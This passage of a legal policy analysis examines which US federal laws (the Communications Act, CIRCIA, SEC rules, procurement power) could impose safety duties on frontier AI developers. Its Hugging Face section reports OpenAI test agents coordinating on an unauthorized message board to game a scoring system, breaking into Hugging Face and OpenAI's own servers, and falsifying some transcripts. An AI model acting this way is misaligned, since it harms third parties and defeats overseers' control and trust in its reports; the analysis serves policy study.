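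An information service offers a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" or otherwise handling information via telecommunications. These services fall under Title I, which gives the FCC few direct powers.

A chatbot fits the second definition far better because it generates new text in response to a user's question rather than carrying the user's information unchanged.

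### How broadband moved out of the FCC's reach

The FCC has reclassified broadband several times in a dispute over net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites or charging them for faster delivery. The FCC could impose strict rules of this kind only if broadband was a telecommunications service. It adopted that classification in 2015 under President Obama, dropped it in a 2018 order under President Trump, and restored it in 2024 under President Biden.

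Courts could accept either classification until *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference in 2024. In January 2025, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held in *In re MCP No. 185* that broadband is an information service and set aside the 2024 rules. A future FCC that wanted to restore its strong powers by reclassifying broadband would have to persuade another court to disagree with the Sixth Circuit. Otherwise, it would need a new law from Congress.

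If Title II doesn't cover a company that only carries data, the case for covering a company whose model writes the data is even weaker. The Sixth Circuit's opinion uses the term "edge providers" for the websites and apps at the ends of the network, such as Netflix and Facebook. The judges wrote that "everyone agrees" these companies offer information services, and a chatbot company is in much the same position.

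Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that supports net neutrality, goes further in *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* It argues that an app that runs over broadband no longer counts as an information service, because an information service has to reach people "via telecommunications" and broadband is now an information service itself. This argument is probably mistaken, because the act separates telecommunications, the transmission itself, from a telecommunications *service*, the sale of transmission to the public. Data can still travel by telecommunications when nobody sells the transmission separately. Whether or not the argument holds, the FCC has no clear power over AI models.

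### Ancillary authority and its limits

The FCC's main argument for regulating beyond its listed powers is a doctrine called ancillary authority. Under this doctrine, the FCC can sometimes regulate a related activity when it must do so to carry out a specific job Congress has given it. For example, Public Knowledge notes that the FCC has used this authority to preempt state regulation of internet phone calls without ever classifying them under Title II.

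Two decisions by the federal appeals court in Washington show the doctrine's limits. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), the court struck down a rule requiring television sets to include copy protection for digital broadcasts. The FCC could regulate the broadcast, but the rule governed what a device did after receiving it. In *MPAA v. FCC* (2002), the court rejected a rule requiring broadcasters to provide spoken descriptions of on-screen action. The FCC's general power over broadcasting did not let it make companies create particular content.

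Both decisions would make it harder for the FCC to defend an AI safety rule. Developers train and test a model before anyone transmits anything to a customer, and the model composes its answer before the network carries it. A rule requiring developers to write and publish safety reports would also make them create content. The FCC would need to name a duty that Congress gave it and explain why it could not perform that duty without regulating models, and such a duty is hard to identify.

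### The September 2025 inquiries

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the FCC to evaluate whether state AI laws interfered with the agency's work under the Communications Act. That September, Chairman Brendan Carr said the agency was exploring whether it could preempt "heavy handed" state laws, but experts were doubtful, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025).

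On September 30, the FCC raised the idea of preempting state and local AI laws in two notices about obstacles to building networks. In the first, an inquiry about wired networks, it used a single sentence to ask whether state or local laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" were effectively prohibiting telecommunications service. In the second, about wireless networks, it asked a similar question and invited the public to "provide legal theories on how the Commission has authority" to preempt such laws. The legal blog Regulatory Oversight quotes both passages. The FCC probably does not have a strong legal theory of its own, since it asked the public for one.

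The notices relied on two provisions. Section 253(a) bars state and local requirements that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" anyone from providing a telecommunications service, and section 253(d) requires the FCC to preempt them. Section 332(c)(7) similarly limits how local governments regulate the placement and construction of wireless facilities such as antennas. The FCC decided in 2018 that the two provisions set the same standard, as it noted in the wireline inquiry (FCC, 2025). Under that standard, a local rule can be unlawful if it "materially inhibits" service, even without banning it.

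Carr described section 253 as protecting "modern infrastructure." Public Knowledge points out that those words are not in the statute, which protects telecommunications services.

### The industry's argument

INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association of network builders and technology companies, argued for preempting state AI laws and described three ways such laws might hold back networks.

The association's best example is that a state might refuse a permit for fiber cables until the builder obtained a certificate about its use of AI. The requirement would directly delay a network that carries phone calls, and the FCC already uses section 253 against slow or expensive permits.

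State laws might stop carriers from using AI to route traffic, detect fraud or block robocalls. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's comments (Crenshaw, 2025) also supported FCC action on barriers to network deployment. The FCC could plausibly preempt a state law that seriously disrupts a phone network, but it would need evidence about that particular law.

The third argument is much broader. INCOMPAS said that differing state laws make demand for AI uncertain, which discourages companies from building the networks that AI will use. According to Telecompetitor, INCOMPAS counted 1,025 state bills on AI development in 2025, but most bills never pass. The argument could also apply to almost anything that reduces internet traffic. For example, a state privacy law that made people watch fewer videos would also reduce demand for fiber.

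Even INCOMPAS's stronger arguments do not apply to the state laws that matter most for frontier safety. California's S.B. 53 may burden OpenAI by requiring it to publish a safety framework, but that requirement does not prevent carriers such as AT&T from connecting calls.

### The opposition of 23 attorneys general

The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed preemption in December 2025. The coalition was bipartisan, with Tennessee and Utah joining California and New Jersey. In their filing, the California Attorney General's *Reply Comments of the States of Arizona, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware* (2025), they described AI as a kind of software, which the FCC had never tried to regulate. They argued that AI companies use telecommunications but do not provide it.

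The attorneys general also cited a 2008 appeals court decision, *Sprint v. County of San Diego*, which held that the mere possibility that a law will prohibit service is not enough to preempt it under section 253. The FCC had not identified any state AI law that was preventing anyone from offering phone service. The attorneys general also invoked the major questions doctrine and argued that the FCC could displace a traditional state function only if Congress had made that power unmistakably clear.

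The attorneys general warned, for example, that the FCC's theory could prevent a state court from disciplining a lawyer for filing a brief full of citations that an AI system had invented. The example is somewhat unfair, since the FCC would still have to find an effect on telecommunications, but it shows how little the notice specified. The FCC had not defined AI or listed the laws it might preempt, so the attorneys general argued that the public had no real chance to comment on a preemption rule. The FCC could fix that defect by publishing a more specific proposal, but this would not fix any lack of authority.

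Opposition also came from within the FCC. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez (2025) called the agency's authority over state AI laws "dubious at best" and urged it to focus on areas where its legal authority was firm.

### What Executive Order 14365 asked for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and requested a policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, which the agency later proposed. Section 6, as printed in the Federal Register, directed the FCC chairman to begin a proceeding on "a Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would preempt conflicting state laws.

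The order directed the FCC only to decide whether to adopt the standard. The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and the FCC's own 90 days would begin only when that list was published.

This proposal was unusual for frontier safety because an order meant to reduce regulation could have produced the first general federal duty on developers to report on their models. But the order's stated policy was a "minimally burdensome" national framework. A weak federal standard that displaced S.B. 53 could leave the public with less information than before.

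Carr responded the next day that the FCC would start the proceeding, according to Roy (2025) in *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*. The following week, Bracken (2025) reported a more cautious position in *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order to ban*.

### Preempting what the FCC cannot regulate

The FCC already lost on this issue in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019). Its 2018 order had given up most of its own authority over broadband and tried to stop states from regulating broadband themselves. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the order but struck down the blanket ban on state rules, writing that where the FCC has no power to regulate, it "equally lacks the power to preempt state law." California went on to enforce its own net neutrality law.

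Public Knowledge applies this reasoning to AI. A federal policy of leaving an industry alone does not give an agency authority. Supporters of the 2018 order argued for years that information services should be free of FCC regulation, which also made it harder for the agency to protect those services from state regulation.

Supporters of preemption have a reasonable reply on section 253, because Congress used that section to forbid certain state requirements regardless of their subject. The FCC does not run city streets, but it can preempt a city's excessive fee for laying cable under one. Similarly, it might preempt an AI law that actually stopped a carrier from offering service, even without general power over AI.

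That reply does not support the disclosure standard, because Section 253 removes state requirements but does not provide for federal replacements. To make developers file reports, the FCC would need the power to regulate developers. If the standard were voluntary, a developer could comply with state law without breaking any federal rule, so there would be no direct conflict to justify preemption. The executive order cannot give the FCC power over developers either, since it requires agencies to act "consistent with applicable law."

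The FCC is testing a related theory on broadband. Its 2026 proposal on wired networks suggests that states may not impose extra requirements on a telecommunications network because it also carries other services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026) notes that the FCC gave state regulation of broadband prices as an example of what it might find unlawful. A cable industry group has argued that the agency has this power, according to Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*. If courts agree, the FCC could preempt state rules for an information service that it cannot fully regulate itself. The theory still would not directly cover AI developers, because it depends on owning or building a network that can carry telecommunications.

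### What the FCC has done since

The FCC followed up its wireline inquiry on June 25, 2026, with a proposal about permits. In the official summary, the FCC (2026) describes a 120-day deadline for state and local decisions, limits on fees, and the restriction on extra requirements. Neither the summary nor *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026) mentions state AI laws. The period for replies to public comments ended on November 5.

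Even this narrower proposal may exceed the FCC's authority. Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*, supported asking for comments but observed that section 253(d) provides for preempting a particular requirement after the FCC finds a violation. She read this as suggesting case-by-case decisions rather than blanket rules. On that reading, the FCC would have to examine state AI laws one at a time and show how each affected a telecommunications service.

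The FCC is more confident of its authority over telephone lines than over AI. In November 2026, it preempted California's rules on retiring copper networks, clearing the way for an AT&T plan (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Preempts California Copper Retirement Rules*).

As of early December 2026, the FCC does not appear to have opened a proceeding on an AI disclosure standard. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed the main federal attempts of the past year to override state AI laws: the executive order, a White House legislative framework and the Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement.

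### AI voices in robocalls

The FCC has clear power over one use of AI, generating voices for phone calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which is part of the Communications Act, generally requires a caller to have the recipient's consent before using an "artificial or prerecorded voice." In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that used a fake version of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary. The next month, the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice is "artificial" under the 1991 law.

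This ruling was easy to defend because Congress had already regulated the calls and the statute's wording fits AI voices. That summer the FCC went further and proposed that robocallers disclose their use of AI, as reported in The Verge's *The FCC proposes requiring robocallers to disclose when they’re using AI*. By October 2026 it was considering a conservative group's request to loosen the rules on political calls, including those with AI voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

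The consent rule applies to whoever makes the call, so a developer does not break it by releasing a model that can imitate any voice.

### The president's wartime powers under section 606

Section 606 of the act gives emergency powers to the president rather than the FCC. Section 606(c) lets the president close radio stations or authorize the government to take them over after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. The president can also shut down devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles." Congress added this language early in the Cold War because it feared that enemy bombers would follow radio signals to American cities.

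Section 606(c) is a poor fit for AI. It lets the president close a device that emits radiation only if the device could serve as a navigational aid more than five miles away. Computer chips emit weak radiation when they run, but a data center's chips could not guide an aircraft from that distance. A president could try to use another part of the provision, which allows him to suspend or amend the FCC's rules for a wider group of devices. But those rules concern matters such as radio interference, so changing them would not give him control of the models running on the devices.

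Section 606(d) covers wired communications and fits the internet better. It lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication," but only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. The power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does, and Congress can end it sooner. The government could argue that a data center is such a facility because it sends and receives data over cables. A developer would answer that its data center runs software and that a separate company provides the connection.

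The president might avoid that argument by closing the cables that serve the data center. This could make a model unavailable to the public almost immediately, along with everything else that depended on those cables. It would be an extraordinary step, and it would not affect copies of the model that people had already downloaded. A court would probably be very skeptical of a president who proclaimed a threat of war to delay a product launch.

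### The five duties under the Communications Act

The Communications Act already supports close equivalents of the five duties for carriers and makers of radio equipment, but it gives the FCC no clear power to impose any of them on a frontier developer.

| Duty | Companies the FCC regulates | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Report on training and test results | Carriers can be made to file regular reports on their business | The disclosure standard in Executive Order 14365 would need authority that the FCC does not appear to have |
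| Report incidents | Carriers must report major network outages | A carrier might have to report an outage that an AI system caused, but the system's developer would not |
| Secure the model | Carriers must protect certain customer data | No power over how a developer protects its weights |
| Submit to outside testing before release | Many phones and other radio devices need laboratory tests before sale, mainly for interference and radiation exposure | No power to require safety tests of a model |
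| Delay or stop release when ordered | The FCC can revoke a carrier's authority to operate | No FCC power; in a war or threat of war, the president might cut a data center's connections under section 606(d) |

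## Cyber incident reporting law and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, covers many more industries than the FCC's outage rules. It requires companies in vital industries to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Because the duty falls on the company that suffers the incident, the law requires little of a developer whose own model carries out the attack. This happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

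### What the 2022 act requires

A "covered entity" must belong to one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, health care and information technology, and meet a definition that CISA sets by rule. The act requires CISA to consider how much damage an attack on such a company could do, how likely attackers are to target it, and whether breaking in would help someone disrupt critical infrastructure. The last factor specifically includes access to tools for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). That factor fits frontier developers well, because someone who steals a model that can find software flaws can use it for hacking.

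A "covered cyber incident" is a substantial incident that a covered entity experiences. CISA defines "substantial" within limits set by the act. The act excludes near misses, in which an occurrence "imminently, but not actually" jeopardizes a computer system or the information on it.

A covered entity must report a covered incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. It must update its report when it learns something substantially new, until it has resolved the incident.

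If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it can ask the company for information. If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA can issue a subpoena, and the attorney general can ask a court to enforce it. The act sets no fine for a late report, but the court can hold a company in contempt for defying it. CISA can also pass information from a subpoena to prosecutors and regulators.

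CIRCIA protects companies that report on time. The public cannot obtain the reports under freedom of information law, nobody can sue a company for filing one, and the report is not admissible as evidence in a lawsuit. Regulators generally cannot take action against a company using information they obtained only through a CIRCIA report. These protections encourage candor, but they also make the act a poor first step toward stricter AI rules, because an agency that wanted to impose safety conditions on a developer would usually need to learn about the incident some other way.

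### A rule still under review

None of these duties applies yet, because CISA has not finished the rule they depend on. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, as of November 10, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024. The proposal would cover any company in the 16 sectors that exceeded the Small Business Administration's size limit for its industry. The limits are based on either number of employees or annual revenue, depending on the industry. For software publishers, the limit at the time was $47 million in annual revenue.

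Smaller companies could also qualify under tests written for their sector. In information technology, the proposal would cover a company of any size that did one of the following:

- knowingly supplied the federal government with information technology products or services
- developed and still sold or maintained certain security-critical software, such as programs with privileged access to a computer
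- made or installed technology for controlling industrial equipment
- performed certain functions in the internet's domain name system.

The proposal has no separate category for AI developers, but the largest would probably qualify on size alone, as companies in the information technology sector. Those that sell to federal agencies would qualify a second way. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* gives an estimate of 316,244 affected entities.

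Mascellino reports that many comments asked CISA for a narrower scope and a lighter burden. The act required a final rule within 18 months of the proposal, but CISA missed the October 2025 deadline. It then aimed for May 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA delays cyber incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure*. A lapse in the department's funding postponed public meetings planned for that spring, so CISA held them in June. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes those meetings as offering clues to how CISA might settle the main disputes.

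CISA sent the final rule to the White House budget office for review on October 1, 2026. It was still under review on November 10, and no final rule appears to have come out since. The law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the text was not public and that it was unclear how much CISA had changed. The size tests and the information technology criteria could therefore differ in the final version.

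The rule should at least be easier to defend in court than most of the AI rules considered so far, because Congress ordered CISA to write it and expressly left the two central definitions to the agency. A company could still argue that CISA had defined "critical infrastructure" too broadly, but it could hardly argue that CISA had read a new power to require reports into an old statute.

### What happened at Hugging Face

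On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began a round of tests in which tens of thousands of AI agents tried to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to see how capable the models were. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Mistakes in the tests made some of the agents' tasks impossible.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Much of this material was about how to make the automated scoring system accept false solutions. The effort led to an attack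 on Hugging Face that began on July 11 and involved about 700 agents.

OpenAI (2026) initially described the attack as an attempt to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to learn how the scoring system worked. The difference matters for understanding the models, but probably not for applying CIRCIA, which focuses on what happened to the victim's systems.

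The agents gained access to some internal datasets and to credentials for Hugging Face's services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that they had tampered with the public models on its platform. The company published this account on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI took several more days to make the connection. According to its later technical report, its staff began investigating after a security alert on July 19. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies compared what they knew. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on July 21.

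### Did Hugging Face have to report?

Hugging Face had no duty to report to CISA because the reporting rule was not in force. It reported to law enforcement voluntarily. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* says Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch with it on July 20.

Hugging Face probably would have had to report the break-in under the 2024 proposal. It provides software and data hosting, which places it in the information technology sector, and its revenue is probably above the small-business limit. The incident would also have to be substantial, which under the proposal includes a "substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability" in a company's systems or a disruption of its business. OpenAI's technical report describes agents running code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloading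 four private code repositories. A substantial loss of confidentiality is enough by itself, even though Hugging Face's public service was unharmed.

The 72 hours would have started when Hugging Face reasonably believed that a covered incident had occurred. If that was Monday, July 13, the report would have been due on Thursday, July 16, the day the company published a blog post disclosing the break-in. The post would not have satisfied the duty, which requires a report to CISA.

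A report on that date could not have named OpenAI. After OpenAI called on July 20, Hugging Face would have had to send CISA an update, because the call gave it important new information. The government would have learned from that update which developer was responsible, but only because OpenAI had told Hugging Face.

Some of Hugging Face's customers might have had to report too. The proposal covers unauthorized access to a company's private information through a breach at its data host. If agents had opened a bank's private dataset on Hugging Face, for example, the bank might have had to file its own report within 72 hours.

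### Did OpenAI have to report?

OpenAI, as the source of the attack, would have had no duty to report it even if the proposed rule had been in force. The act applies to a covered entity that "experiences" an incident, and it was Hugging Face that experienced the break-in. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) found no federal requirement to report on internal models or incidents. State laws might not have required a report either. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the break-in may not meet their definitions.

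But OpenAI's agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems, which provides a stronger basis for applying CIRCIA. On July 5, three days before the Hugging Face episode began, OpenAI's staff found that agents in an earlier run of the same test had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline, made some fixes, and resumed testing on July 7. On July 19, agents again gained high-level control of part of the company's research systems, and OpenAI had to rebuild some of them.

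OpenAI would almost certainly be a covered entity under the proposal, but its lawyers would have two good arguments that these were not covered incidents. The first is that an incident must happen "without lawful authority," and OpenAI had started the agents itself. The second is that the act excludes incidents that someone causes in good faith at the request of the system's owner, an exclusion that protects ordinary penetration testing. CISA could answer that OpenAI had authorized attacks on practice targets, not on the servers that ran the test.

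The second argument is that the damage was not substantial. OpenAI said the activity did not affect customer data or the availability of its products. This argument seems stronger for the July 5 discovery, which concerned one internal server, than for July 19.

If the July 5 discovery had counted, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face. Even with the report, CISA could not have ordered OpenAI to stop testing and might not have understood the danger in time. CISA could subpoena OpenAI if it believed the company had failed to report a compromise of its own systems, but not simply because OpenAI's models had attacked someone else.

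Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behavior comes from access that OpenAI chose to give. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and received more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI paid no fee but provided free use of its models, and it could redact confidential information. The investigators acknowledge that trying not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A CIRCIA report would have come sooner but with much less detail. It would also have relied on OpenAI's records, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents.

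The White House does not appear to have filled this gap. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the version of the White House's voluntary AI framework that companies saw in early August had no process for public incident reporting.

### A dangerous test result with no victim

If the agents had stayed inside the test but shown that they could break into a hospital's network, CIRCIA would not have required OpenAI to report this alarming finding to anyone. No actual system would have been in jeopardy, and the act excludes incidents that are merely imminent. CISA could not change this by rule because the exclusion is in the statute.

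The same is true of a model that gives good instructions for making a pathogen or deceives its testers. These results may be more important than a data breach, but they are not cyber incidents. If a thief later stole the model, the theft would probably be reportable, and the test result would matter only as background.

Arnold and Llerena argue for a different kind of reporting law, under which developers would report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks. This would include unexpected results, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures, even if nobody was harmed. Developers would have longer to report events that need no emergency response. But "unexpected" is hard to define, so a developer might report everything or very little. Arnold and Llerena would have an agency refine the categories by rule, which would require new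 legislation. For now, developers can voluntarily report cyber incidents to CISA, and Mascellino notes that a federal program can protect such information from public disclosure.

### Disclosure to investors

A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires public companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The attorney general can delay a disclosure that would seriously threaten national security or public safety.

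This disclosure is public, whereas a CIRCIA report is confidential. But investors care about the company's value, so an incident could reveal a lot about AI risk and still not be material. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars might reasonably decide that a brief loss of control during testing would not affect its share price.

Hugging Face and OpenAI do not appear to have had publicly traded shares in July 2026, so the rule would not have applied to either. It does apply to Alphabet and Microsoft, but it concerns threats to a company's own systems and information. If an Alphabet model broke into another company, the break-in alone would not necessarily trigger the four-day deadline, though Alphabet might have to tell investors about lawsuits or other large costs.

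### Declaring a significant incident

The government can also respond to an attack without waiting for a CIRCIA report. A 2021 law lets the secretary of homeland security, after consulting the national cyber director, declare a "significant incident" if ordinary resources are unlikely to be enough. The incident must be likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public health. It may have already occurred or be likely to occur imminently, so this power covers some of the near misses that CIRCIA leaves out.

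A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the secretary can renew it. CISA then coordinates the federal response and can draw on a special fund, for which Congress provided $100 million over five years. The money can pay for finding intruders, analyzing malicious software and replacing damaged equipment, including at private companies.

This would be useful if an escaped model were attacking hospitals, because CISA could help them recover. But the declaration would not let CISA enter the developer's offices or order the developer to shut the model down. The secretary does not appear to have declared a significant incident over the Hugging Face break-in, which the company contained with its own staff and outside specialists. The power to declare one expires in November 2028 unless Congress renews it.

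### The threat-sharing law that expires on December 11

On July 20, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials and other clues and realized they were investigating the same attack. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages but does not require companies to exchange this kind of technical information. It protects companies from lawsuits over proper sharing, exempts that sharing from antitrust law, and limits how regulators can use what companies send the government.

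The 2015 act lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported that the September 2026 funding package moved the expiry date to December 11, the same as the Defense Production Act's.

A longer renewal has been stuck in the Senate. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists on adding a provision about speech. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that business groups asked Congress in November to put a 10-year renewal in the annual defense policy bill. No renewal appears to have passed by early December.

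If the law lapses again, companies can still share information, and what they shared earlier keeps its protection, but their lawyers are likely to be more cautious about new exchanges. That would be a particular problem for attacks by AI agents, because the developer and the victim may each hold part of the evidence. The law is less useful for sharing safety research. A warning that a model is helping attackers exploit a specific flaw would probably qualify as threat information, but a finding that the model flatters its users would not.

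### If AI developers became critical infrastructure

Designating AI developers as critical infrastructure would do little to regulate them, because the label carries few duties. In January 2017, for example, the Department of Homeland Security designated election systems as critical infrastructure. Election officials got priority for federal cybersecurity help and a formal way to share information with the government, but the department gained no power over how states ran elections.

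A similar designation for frontier developers could give them a federal agency to work with, regular threat briefings and priority for CISA's help. It would also support the argument that attacks on them are a matter of national defense under the Defense Production Act, which defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure.

It might change little under CIRCIA, because the largest developers probably already belong to the information technology sector. An entirely new AI sector could even cause a legal problem, because CIRCIA defines the sectors by reference to a 2013 presidential directive, and a company could argue that a sector created later falls outside the act. CISA would do better to name frontier developers in its criteria for information technology companies, using the factor about hacking tools. If the final rule omits them, CISA would probably need another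 round of notice and comment to add them.

Even then, CISA would receive reports only when someone had compromised a developer's systems. The designation would not let CISA test models or set security standards for their weights.

### The 2022 act and the five duties

1. Report on training and test results: CIRCIA does not support this duty. CISA can ask about tests only so far as they help explain an incident that has already happened.

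2. Report incidents: this is the act's purpose, and once the rule takes effect it should firmly support reports of attacks on frontier developers, including the theft of model weights. A developer whose model attacks someone else has nothing to report unless its own systems suffer too.

3. Secure the model: the act can make a developer describe the defenses that failed. It cannot make the developer improve them.

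4. Submit to outside testing before release: neither the reporting act nor the significant-incident power allows this.

5. Delay or stop release when ordered: CISA has no such power, even during a declared significant incident.

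## Federal purchasing and the supply-chain designation of Anthropic

A federal agency that buys a model can ask in the contract for the developer to test the model and protect its weights, neither of which CISA can order. The agency needs no regulatory power to do this because the developer agrees to the terms in return for payment.

The developer can also refuse the terms, as Anthropic did in its February 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier from some or all federal contracts. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

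### How far a purchasing condition can reach

The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act, is meant to give the government an "economical and efficient" system for buying goods and services. It lets the president set policies he considers necessary to carry it out. Presidents have used it to attach conditions to contracts across the government.

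Some of these conditions affected much more than the contract. President Carter barred companies from large federal contracts unless they kept wages and prices across their whole business within anti-inflation guidelines. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the policy because lower prices would save the government money. But the court said it was not writing the president a "blank check" and required a close link between a condition and economy or efficiency.

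In September 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to add a contract clause making contractors follow federal COVID-19 guidance, which required them to have their employees vaccinated. The guidance also covered employees who only shared a workplace with people doing federal work. The administration argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, so contractors would finish their work sooner and at lower cost.

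Three federal appeals courts ruled against the mandate at a preliminary stage. The Eleventh Circuit, in *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), found no clear authorization for it in the Procurement Act. In *Louisiana v. Biden* (2022), the Fifth Circuit objected that the government's theory had no obvious limit, since it would also let a president order contractors' employees to lose weight. The Sixth Circuit, in *Kentucky v. Biden* (2023), said the act concerned the efficiency of the government's purchasing system, not of contractors' workforces.

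The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023), holding that the major questions doctrine did not apply to a president managing the government's purchases. Biden withdrew the mandate a few weeks later, and the court vacated its decision because the case was moot. The Supreme Court never ruled on the issue.

Conditions on the contract work itself are legally safer, though still open to challenge. In 2025, the Fifth Circuit upheld a $15 minimum wage for workers on federal contracts, but the Ninth Circuit had ruled against the same policy in 2024.

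### A testing clause for AI models

Suppose a president orders agencies to put the following clause, invented for this example, in every contract for a frontier model:

> Before delivering a model, the developer will let an independent tester approved by the agency check it for hidden or unreliable behavior and for the ability to assist cyberattacks or biological weapons development. The developer will give the agency the results and deliver the model only after the agency accepts them.

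The Administrative Procedure Act exempts contracts from notice and comment, but a separate procurement statute generally requires agencies to publish significant purchasing policies for comment. Agencies can skip this step in urgent circumstances.

The clause has a closer link to efficient purchasing than the vaccine mandate had. An agency that uses a model to write software needs to know whether the software will work. The biological weapons test is harder to justify as quality control, because a model's knowledge of pathogens does not make it worse at processing benefit claims. The agency could argue that an employee or intruder might misuse its copy of the model.

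The clause would not stop the developer from releasing the same model to the public before the agency accepted the test results. If the government and public versions shared the same weights, one test could cover both, but only delivery to the agency would have to wait.

A president could go further and require contractors to test every frontier model they develop, including models the government never buys. The LawAI survey suggests a funding condition of this kind, which would bar untested releases. *Kahn* is the best precedent for such a condition, because Carter's guidelines also covered business unrelated to federal contracts. The government could also argue that a company with careless testing practices is a less reliable supplier. But the three vaccine rulings are precedents against the condition, and a court would probably see it as an attempt to regulate AI through the purchasing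 system. A developer that wanted the contract might accept the condition anyway, but a competitor that refused could sue.

### The order on "woke AI"

The government already uses contract terms to influence how models behave. President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," sets two principles for the large language models that agencies buy. The models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and neutral rather than favoring "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

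The order requires agencies to write these principles into their contracts. If a vendor breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to obtain basic documents from vendors, including an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's abilities and limits, and to give users a way to report bad answers. Agencies can also ask for details about training and the results of bias tests. A later president could use the same arrangement for safety by asking for the results of cyberattack and biological weapons tests.

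The order applies only to models the government buys. It says the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace." This limit also makes the order easier to defend constitutionally. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a funding condition that required health groups to adopt the government's view on prostitution as their own policy. The government can choose what it pays for, but it cannot use the funding to control what recipients say elsewhere. A developer could therefore supply a neutral model to an agency and sell a more opinionated one to everyone else.

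The terms are hard to enforce consistently because "neutral" is vague. A safety clause would be easier to enforce if it named particular tests and passing scores, though the agency would have to keep updating them.

### The contract dispute with Anthropic

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company could not enforce these limits technically or see directly how the military used the models. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

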